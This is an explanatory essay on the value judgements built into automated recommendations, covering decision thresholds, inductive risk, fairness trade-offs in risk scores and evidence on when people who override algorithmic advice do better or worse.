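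A design can reduce a user's responsibility when it removes a choice or hides a fact that the user needs. The operators at Three Mile Island were less to blame because a light on their panel led them to believe that an open valve was shut. This holds whether or not the light contained a value. A technology can also give its users new duties. In the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided close races by eye, and nobody could fairly blame them for an honest mistake. Miller notes that soon after photo-finish cameras became available, the judges had to use them. Similarly, a radiologist whose hospital has reliable software may one day be at fault for not consulting it.

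## What value judgements are built into an automated recommendation?

Suppose the radiologist consults the software, and it estimates a 20 per cent chance that a scan shows cancer. Whether she should order more tests also depends on how bad it would be to alarm a healthy person and how bad it would be to miss a tumour. If the software shows her only a flag and not the estimate, somebody else has already weighed those two errors for her. That weighing affects which patients have a biopsy, though philosophers may disagree about whether it puts a value into the software.

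### Where to draw the line

Let *p* be the probability of cancer, C_FP the harm from a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the harm from a miss (a false negative). Harm here includes pain, fear and financial cost. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no harm.

- Flagging the scan is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
- Leaving it unflagged is a mistake only if the patient has cancer, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN.

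Flagging is better when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The table applies this to the scan with a probability of 0.2, counting a false alarm as 1.

| How bad is a miss? | Threshold | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of not flagging | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as bad as a false alarm | 1/10 = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Flag |
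| Equally bad | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Don't flag |

Two hospitals could therefore agree completely about the scan and still want opposite recommendations.

Correct decisions have downsides too, since a patient whose cancer is found still has to go through treatment. The formula still works because, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) pointed out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a choice between two actions depends only on the differences between their outcomes. C_FN can stand for how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to find it, and C_FP for how much worse it is to flag a healthy scan than to clear it.

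The formula can also be used to work out the value judgement implied by a threshold. Anyone who sets a threshold *t* acts as if a miss were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not they have thought about it. A threshold of 0.02 implies that a miss is 49 times as bad. People who do think about the ratio can disagree widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which discusses tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Those ratios give thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.06. A defendant with a 20 per cent chance of reoffending would count as low risk under the first threshold and high risk under the second.

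Making software as accurate as possible still involves a value judgement. Accuracy, the share of cases the software gets right, counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, so maximising it amounts to choosing a threshold of 0.5. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 scans showed a cancer and the software flagged 90 of them. If it also flags 500 healthy scans, it makes 510 errors and is 94.9 per cent accurate. A program that never flags anything makes only 100 errors, so it is 99 per cent accurate but useless. Counting each miss as nine false alarms gives that program a weighted error total of 900, compared with 590 for the original software. This weighting is closer to a hospital's priorities.

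### Could an adviser just report the probability?

Philosophers of science argued about this problem long before hospitals had such software. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

1. A scientist's work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
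3. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter.
5. Therefore scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People rightly demand much better evidence that the drug is safe. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, and Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk.

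Jeffrey rejected the first premise. Writing a year after the Cutter Laboratories polio cases, he gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify injecting a pet monkey but too low for a child. If a scientist just accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe, either the doctor or the vet gets the wrong answer. Always applying the strictest standard would not help, because the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability, which is *p* in the formula, and let the doctor and the vet each supply the costs and decide what to do.

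Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which also requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This seems too hasty, since the scientist has to write down some number. Jeffrey admitted that his own view had serious, possibly fatal, difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, but he insisted that they didn't make Rudner's view defensible.

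Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made the more practical objection that scientists take inductive risks while collecting and classifying data, long before anyone calculates a probability. She described a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed dioxin to rats for two years and looked for tumours in slides of the rats' livers. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990, and each evaluation produced different tumour counts. The seven experts in the 1990 evaluation disagreed so often that they settled the doubtful slides by majority vote.

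A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which endangers the public. One who classifies them all as cancer may burden industry with needless regulation. Not telling the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but it couldn't do so fully here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the doubtful growths were in those livers. The decisions had practical effects, since Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 evaluation. Douglas argued that where the evidence is unclear, a scientist should consider who will suffer if the classification is wrong, though she did not think that anyone may report a tumour because they want to see one.

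Medical software that learns from scans labelled by doctors has the same problem. If the doctors labelled every faint shadow as cancer, the software will learn to give faint shadows a high probability of cancer, and a radiologist who sees only that probability cannot tell how the doctors labelled the shadows.

Jeffrey's reply partly survives, because people can check probabilities against results. If a hospital follows up the scans to which the software gave a probability of 0.2, about one in five should show cancer. When they do, it matters little what the developers cared about when building it. The check is weaker when the "result" is itself a disputed judgement, as it was with the rat livers. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, similarly finds some of the arguments that learning algorithms must contain values too hasty, but agrees that building one in practice inevitably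 involves some value judgements.

### Software that outputs only a flag

Jeffrey's reply fails for software that shows only a flag, because the user never sees the probability. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, examines programs that sort cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. He argues that the available data do not settle which of many possible models to build, so the modellers need social values to decide how much each kind of error should count.

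The user cannot easily undo the choice of threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a flagged scan could have a probability of 0.11 or 0.95. A radiologist who thinks the threshold should be 0.5 has to work out which flagged scans to take seriously. One who prefers 0.05 is in a worse position, because the extra scans she wants to follow up are hidden among thousands of unflagged ones.

The developer could display the probability beside the flag, or let each hospital set its own threshold. Either would be an improvement, provided that the number really is a probability. Developers sometimes make errors of one kind count for more during training. Suppose that they count every missed cancer nine times and that the software learns perfectly from this. A scan with a true probability of 0.2 will then receive a score of

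(9 × 0.2) / (9 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.69

A radiologist who considers the two errors equally bad and mistakes this score for a probability will follow up the scan because 0.69 is more than 0.5. By her own values, she should not follow it up. The developers' preference has affected her decision even though she chose the threshold herself.

People can also have good reasons to prefer something simpler than a probability. A radiologist with a hundred scans to read may not have time to reconsider the consequences of error for each one. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by examining the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. Her point applies even to software that replaces the flag with three categories, such as low, medium and high, because somebody has to decide where "high" begins. A flag is therefore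 acceptable in principle, but its users need to know the threshold and the reasons for it.

Somebody also has to decide whether a prediction is good enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes, with poor results. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could make social policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could waste public money and harm the people the policy was supposed to help. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which mistake to guard against more carefully.

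### What the software predicts

Even a perfectly calibrated probability may be the probability of the wrong outcome. A well-known example is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's risk scores with the health of patients who described themselves as Black or White. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness.

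The bias came from the target, the quantity that developers train a program to predict. The developers had chosen future spending on health care as a stand-in for future illness. Sick people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and they received lower scores. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, notes that the program predicted costs accurately. Even a perfect forecast of spending would have ranked many sick people too low.

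To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and his colleagues simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced patients above the cut-off with less healthy Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They found that the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. According to the slides, health systems applied this one algorithm to 70 million patients a year.

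Spending was a bad target for finding the people who most needed help, though it would have been reasonable for an insurer planning next year's budget. Choosing a different target would not have removed every value judgement. Counting chronic illnesses, for example, gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one. The sickest patients are also not always those whom extra care would help most, so a hospital has to decide which group it wants to find.

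Employers face a similar choice. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, imagines a company that wants software to pick out good job applicants. The company could define a good employee as one who sells the most or one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from the office and depend on unreliable buses, judging by punctuality will count against them even when they do the job better. He also describes a British medical school that trained a program in the 1980s on its earlier admissions decisions. The program reproduced the bias in those decisions against women and people with an immigrant background.

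The radiologist should therefore ask what her software was trained to identify as "cancer". It may have learned to predict what another doctor would call suspicious, or what a biopsy would confirm. Neither is quite the same as a cancer that would harm the patient, since some tumours grow so slowly that they never cause harm. Software that is very good at finding such tumours could lead to many people having treatment they don't need.

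### Who bears the errors

A threshold that gives an acceptable balance of errors overall may still distribute them unevenly between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both statements can be true.

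| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and will reoffend | 400 (80% of those rated high) | 160 (80% of those rated high) |
| Will reoffend but rated low risk | 100 (20% of reoffenders) | 40 (20% of reoffenders) |
| Won't reoffend but rated high risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A high rating is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, and the program misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each. Yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high rating as a harmless person in group B. The reason is that the groups have different *base rates*, the proportions who will reoffend. Chouldechova gives the general relation. If *b* is the base rate, *V* the share of high ratings that are right, and *M* the share of reoffenders missed, then

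false alarm rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

The false alarm rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have different base rates but the same *V*, they cannot have both the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 Florida defendants, in which the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

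Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, for example, 30 per cent reoffend.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who won't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
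- *Balance for the positive class*: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those situations nearly holds. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, so a judge who estimates risks without a computer faces the same conflict. The conflict is therefore no reason to prefer human judgement to software.

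Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and every choice has a drawback. In the example, rating another 120 harmless people in group B as high risk would make the false alarm rates equal, but it would help nobody in group A, and a high rating in group B would then be right only half the time. Rating fewer people in group A as high risk would protect more of its harmless members, but the program would probably miss more reoffenders there, and some of their victims might live in the same neighbourhoods.

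The purpose of the rating affects the choice. A false alarm harms the person rated if a high rating leads to a longer sentence, but if it leads to extra help, as in the health programme, the people harmed are those the program misses. The base rates also need checking, because studies of reoffending usually count arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high, and a program can look equally reliable for both groups while overstating that group's risk of reoffending.

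### Trusting the prediction and rejecting the recommendation

A user can accept the software's prediction and still have a good reason to reject its recommendation. Suppose the scan with a probability of 0.2 belongs to a woman of 88 with a weak heart, for whom a biopsy would be dangerous. After talking to the radiologist, she decides that a miss would be only twice as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is therefore 1/3, while the software's is 0.1. Since 0.2 is below her threshold, the radiologist can override the flag while accepting the estimate.

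The law may set a different threshold from the one built into a tool. A judge might trust a tool's estimate that a defendant has a 7 per cent chance of reoffending, but see that it rates him high risk because its designers considered missing a reoffender 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the law allows detention only on much stronger grounds, the judge should release him. Likewise, an official who has to distribute help according to need can accept a spending forecast as accurate but decline to use it to decide who gets help.

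This doesn't entitle users to apply whatever trade-off they like. A radiologist may fear being sued for a missed cancer more than an unnecessary biopsy that somebody else will undergo. If every radiologist set her own threshold, two patients with identical scans could receive different treatment depending on who was on duty. A hospital therefore has good reason to agree on a common threshold and to ask radiologists to explain any departure from it. They should say whether they doubt the prediction or disagree with the trade-off, because the two call for different evidence. They can settle a doubt about the prediction by comparing the scan with last year's, but to learn what a patient fears most, they usually have to ask the patient.

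An override of this kind can be right even when it will probably prove unnecessary. If a younger patient considers a missed cancer 30 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold for follow-up is 1/31, or about 0.03. An unflagged scan with a 0.06 probability of cancer is then worth following up, although 94 in 100 such patients will not have cancer. Anyone who judged the radiologist only by how often her overrides found cancer would count most of them as mistakes.

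## When does overriding a recommendation raise the chance of being right?

If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, the radiologist has only one good reason to override her software: to make the final decision more likely to be right. To do this, she has to be able to tell the software's mistakes from its correct answers at least some of the time, which takes more than skill at reading scans.

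### Good and bad overrides

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses four numbers to describe how a person uses advice on a yes-or-no question. It assumes that the person forms an opinion first and keeps it if the machine agrees.

- *p*_H is the person's accuracy when working alone.
- *p*_AI is the machine's accuracy.
- HR, the *hit rate*, is how often the person accepts the machine's answer when it is right and her own was wrong.
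- FAR, the *false alarm rate*, is how often she accepts the machine's answer when it is wrong and her own was right. (These false alarms are wrongly accepted advice, not healthy scans with a flag.)

The final decision is right if both were right, if she was right and rejected wrong advice, or if she was wrong and accepted right advice. Adding the three probabilities gives

joint accuracy = *p*_H *p*_AI + *p*_H (1 − *p*_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *p*_H) *p*_AI HR

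Multiplying the accuracies in this way assumes that errors are independent.

Suppose that a radiologist is right 80 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 scans, they divide as follows:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 720 | 80 |
| Radiologist wrong | 180 | 20 |

She makes 900 correct decisions if she always accepts the software's answer and 800 if she always ignores it. The two policies lead to different decisions only in the 260 cases where she and the software disagree. If she settled every disagreement correctly, she would make 980 correct decisions.

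Two radiologists with this accuracy, Adams and Baker, might use the advice differently:

| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| HR | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| FAR | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Good overrides (software was wrong) | 40 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Bad overrides (software was right) | 36 of 180 | 54 of 180 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.904 | 0.894 |

Adams does slightly better than the 0.900 she would get by always accepting the software's answers. Baker catches more of the software's mistakes than Adams, but she also rejects more of its correct answers and would do better by always accepting them.

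Selective overriding beats always accepting if good overrides outnumber bad ones:

*p*_H (1 − *p*_AI)(1 − FAR) > (1 − *p*_H) *p*_AI (1 − HR)

Dividing both sides to separate the person's habits from the two accuracies gives

(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > [*p*_AI / (1 − *p*_AI)] / [*p*_H / (1 − *p*_H)]

The left side is how many times as often she overrides wrong advice as right advice. The right side is the machine's odds of being right divided by hers, here 9/4 = 2.25. Adams's ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 exceeds this, but Baker's ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2 does not. If an update made the software 95 per cent accurate, the right side would rise to 4.75. If Adams kept overriding at the same rates, she would then be right 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if she accepted everything.

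When the person is more accurate than the machine, the right side is less than 1, so even overriding at random beats always accepting. But she could do better still by ignoring the machine, so the harder test is whether accepting some of its answers would make her more accurate than she is alone.

Berger and colleagues also separate the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general willingness to take advice. They borrow two measures from signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen:

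- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)
- response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(HR) + *z*(FAR)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0. A negative *c* means a tendency to accept. Adams and Baker discriminate almost equally well (*d′* is 0.84 for Adams and 0.78 for Baker), but Adams is more willing to accept (*c* is −0.42 for Adams and −0.14 for Baker). If Baker accepted more readily without becoming better at spotting mistakes, she could have an HR of 0.8 and an FAR of about 0.53. Her accuracy would then be about 0.902, and she too would beat the software. In this model, anyone with some ability to discriminate can gain by overriding rarely enough, although the gain may be tiny.

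### When both make the same mistakes

Some scans are hard for everybody. Suppose that Adams and the software are both wrong on 60 of the 1,000 scans instead of 20, while their separate accuracies stay the same. She is now right on only 40 of the software's 100 mistakes, and the software is right on 140 of her 200 mistakes. With the same HR and FAR, she makes 20 good overrides and 28 bad ones, and her accuracy falls to 0.892. If she misread every scan that the software misreads, none of her overrides would help.

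Some overlap seems to be normal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared people's answers with a machine's in six datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to geopolitical forecasts. People and machines agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

Counting good and bad overrides still works when errors overlap. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use this count to state when a pair achieves *synergy*, meaning that it is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. They prove that if the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person leaves agreed answers alone, synergy occurs exactly when good overrides outnumber bad ones. Only overrides can make the pair's accuracy differ from the machine's, so a surplus of good ones makes the pair more accurate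 than the machine, and therefore more accurate than the person. If the person is more accurate than the machine, synergy requires that switching to the machine's answers corrects more of the person's mistakes than it introduces.

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used simulated advice.

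| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Clinicians with advice | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflamed small bowel (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
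| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Advice improved the clinicians' accuracy every time. Where the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, however, bad overrides outnumbered good ones, and the clinicians would have been right more often if they had accepted all of its advice. Clinicians with advice outperformed both the machine alone and clinicians alone only in the three tasks at which the clinicians were better than the machine.

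The spinal study does not quite fit the simple condition, because the orthopaedists sometimes changed their answer even though the machine agreed with it. These changes corrected 10 shared mistakes but spoiled 16 shared right answers, a net loss of 6. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a more general rule, under which the net gain from overrides and the net gain from switching to the machine's answer must each exceed the net loss from changing agreed answers. In this study, the gains were 36 and 33 respectively.

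They call the failures a "dominance trap", suggesting that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. That may happen, but in the knee study the radiologists could barely tell the machine's wrong answers from its right ones. When they disagreed with the machine, they overrode 91 per cent of its wrong answers and 84 per cent of its right ones, so they were still intervening. A more accurate machine also makes synergy arithmetically harder, because it leaves people fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to wrongly override.

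### Where good overrides come from

A person can have a good reason to override a recommendation when she has information about the case that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to calculate a probability of 0.9 that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg, so we should now expect him to stay at home.

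The example works because a broken leg is easy to verify, has a large effect, and is too rare to be in the formula. Most reasons for doubting a prediction are much weaker. Suppose the professor looked tired this afternoon, and he looks tired 1.5 times as often on days when he stays in as on days when he goes out. The odds that he goes out were 9 to 1 and are now 6 to 1, which is still 86 per cent. If a broken leg is 100 times as common on evenings when he stays in, it lowers the original odds to 9 to 100, or about 8 per cent. Overriding a prediction with odds of 9 to 1 raises the chance of being right only if the new evidence is more than nine times as common when the prediction is wrong as when it is right.

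The same reasoning explains the figure of 2.25 for Adams. If errors are independent, she is four times as likely to disagree with the software about a scan when it is wrong (0.8) as when it is right (0.2). Her disagreement therefore lowers the odds that the software is right from 9:1 to 9:4, or 2.25, which means it is still right about 69 per cent of the time when they disagree. To justify overriding it, she needs a further reason strong enough to outweigh those odds.

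A radiologist may have good reason to override software that examines only the image if a patient says that a seat belt bruised her breast in a car accident. Such a bruise can leave a mark resembling a tumour, and the software cannot take the accident into account. The patient's age would be a poor reason to override software that already uses it, because the radiologist would be counting the same evidence twice.

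Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's case for statistical prediction over expert judgement concerns problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Such data may not include, for example, a conversation about a car accident. But people can also imagine exceptions that aren't there. Campagner and colleagues interpret their condition as requiring a person to find real exceptions, Meehl's "broken legs", more often than she invents them.

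A radiologist who knows where the software is weak can be justified in overriding it even if she knows nothing special about the patient. Suppose the software learned mostly from modern scanners, and is right on 855 of 900 scans from those but only 45 of 100 from an old one, so its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. If she is right 80 per cent of the time on both, she could accept its answers for the modern scanners and rely on her own reading for the old one. She would then be right on 855 + 80 = 935 of the 1,000 scans. She could not have worked out which scans to read herself from the software's overall accuracy alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg to the same effect, that rules based only on overall accuracy generally cannot produce synergy.

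One recommendation is to train users on examples of a system's errors, so that they learn its typical failures. This knowledge can go out of date. Suppose a radiologist has learned to override software that often misreads old scans. If the developer then adds thousands of old scans to the training data, a radiologist who keeps overriding the software on such scans may start to be wrong more often than if she accepted its advice.

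To find out whether its radiologists' overrides help, a hospital must record their opinions before they see the advice. Otherwise it can't tell which answers the advice changed. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. However, 20 of the 22 used novices, so the hit rates and false alarm rates they measured may not apply to specialists.

### When checking is not worth the effort

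Adams makes four more correct decisions per 1,000 scans than she would by always accepting the recommendation, so she has to read 250 scans for each additional correct decision. That may be well worth the effort when looking for cancer but not when sorting holiday photographs.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model the choice between accepting an answer and working one out alone. A right answer earns the person γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working it out costs λ in time and effort. With *P*_AI and *P*_H as the chances of being right on the case at hand, the expected values are:

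- accepting: *P*_AI γ − (1 − *P*_AI) β
- working it out: *P*_H γ − (1 − *P*_H) β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ / (γ + β)

Making a decision always takes effort, so a rational person will sometimes accept advice from a machine she knows is less accurate than she is. Suppose an insurance clerk would be right about a claim 90 per cent of the time and her software 85 per cent. If a right decision is worth 100 euros more than a wrong one, and working it out takes 10 euros' worth of her time, she should accept any advice that is at least 80 per cent accurate. That includes the software's, because her extra five percentage points of accuracy are worth only 5 euros. If the difference is worth 1,000 euros, the threshold rises to 89 per cent and she should work it out herself.

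The model is less reassuring when one person has to make the effort of checking and another is harmed by a mistake. A radiologist with a long queue saves time by accepting a flag, but the patient suffers if the flag is wrong, so accepting it may be rational for her but bad for the patient.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could correct this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, with a machine's suggestion for each. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for right answers they had worked out themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3 pence bonus on every picture, and the other could earn a 6 pence bonus only on pictures where the machine was unsure.

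| Bonus for working it out | Accepted the suggestion outright | Accuracy | Pictures finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| On every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Only where the machine was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

A bonus on every picture made people accept far fewer suggestions without making them more accurate. Some admitted that even when they already agreed with the machine, they chose to "solve" the picture just to collect the money. The targeted bonus worked better, especially on pictures that people tended to get right and the machine wrong, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. But it also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished gives roughly 15 right answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16 with no bonus. Targeted checking is therefore worth the extra time when each decision matters a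 great deal, but not when the aim is to get through as many as possible.

### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure they call a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person examines the case independently and breaks the tie, so no one has to judge advice.

If both people have accuracy *p*_H and all errors are independent, the earlier formula still applies, with *p*_H in place of HR and 1 − *p*_H in place of FAR. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9, the result is

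0.72 + 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.928

This is better than the software alone or Adams with its advice. The second radiologist has to read only the 260 disputed scans out of 1,000, so each scan needs an average of 1.26 readers. A majority vote among three radiologists would be right 89.6 per cent of the time and would need an average of 2.32 readers per scan, even if the third read only the scans on which the first two disagreed.

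Even under these ideal assumptions, the tie-breaker procedure beats the machine only if the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the machine's odds. People who are right 80 per cent of the time have odds of 4 to 1, and the square of 4 is 16, so a machine that is right more than 16/17 of the time, or about 94 per cent, does better alone.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker with ordinary advice in ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tie-breaker was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. The simple average of the ten differences is lower, about 3.4 points, probably because three fifths of the pooled cases came from a study of rearrests in which the gain was unusually large.

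The tie-breaker did better because people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker chose the right answer in 71 per cent of such cases. The tie-breaker was worse at catching the machine's mistakes, rejecting 47 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 80 per cent for people with advice. In a typical 100 cases, the person and the machine disagreed in 34, and the machine was right in 21 of those. People with advice therefore settled about 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly, and tie-breakers about 21. Always accepting the machine's answer would also have got 21 right.

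In all six datasets of *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure. The procedure still beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. Berger and colleagues attribute the machine's advantage to the overlap between its errors and people's. The tie-breaker therefore makes most sense where a person must approve the decision anyway, as many laws and hospitals require, or where people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

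Sending disagreements to a second person also requires that person to be good at the task. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the machine was right 87 per cent of the time. Asking a second such person to settle disagreements lost much of the machine's advantage, and in three versions of this task people did better with the machine's advice and an explanation of it. A hospital could avoid this problem by reserving disputed scans for its best readers. In the ten datasets, between 20 and 49 per cent of cases went to a second person because of a disagreement. That would add work for a hospital with one reader per scan but reduce it for a breast-screening programme in which two radiologists already read every scan.

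These tests recombined answers that people had given separately, so no participant knew they were breaking a tie. A radiologist who receives only disputed scans will know that the software disagreed with a colleague. If she also knows which of them called the scan suspicious, her opinion is no longer independent, and she still has to decide how much to trust the software.

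## Do people who override automated advice do better or worse?

In most studies of this question, people who override automated advice do slightly worse on average than if they had always followed it, though a minority do better. This is hard to measure because making a decision often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. An employer who rejects an applicant never learns how well that person would have done the job, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

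### Experts against formulas

Psychologists compared experts with simple formulas long before most professionals had automated advice to override. Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such comparisons in his 1954 book, which contains the broken-leg example. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

These formulas were simple enough for a clerk to apply. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and picked out 21 facts that were associated with success on parole, such as a regular work record. A man got one point for each fact that applied to him. Theodore Sarbin later predicted the first-year grades of students at the University of Minnesota from two numbers, their high-school class rank and their score on an aptitude test. He used a regression equation, which weights each number by how well it predicted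 the grades of earlier students. The university's counsellors had both numbers, other test results and an interview with each student, but they predicted the grades no better than the equation did.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

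Campagner and colleagues say Meehl claimed that the formula both detects more of the people who have a condition and clears more of those who don't, which is a stronger claim than greater overall accuracy. Where that is true, the formula is better no matter how one weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

Most of these studies compared experts against formulas and didn't test experts who could see a formula's answer and change it. Such experts might do better than either experts or formulas alone. But Grove and his colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interview data, so extra information about a case does not always help.

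### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers at fifteen firms who could overrule a test given to applicants for low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest-scoring, middle or lowest group. The firms encouraged them to consider this but let them hire whom they liked. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer when managers had the test results.

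The researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired someone from the middle group although a high-scoring applicant was available. They could not see how long the rejected applicant would have stayed, so they compared managers who chose from similar applicants. Workers hired by managers who made many exceptions left sooner than those hired by managers who made fewer. If managers made exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

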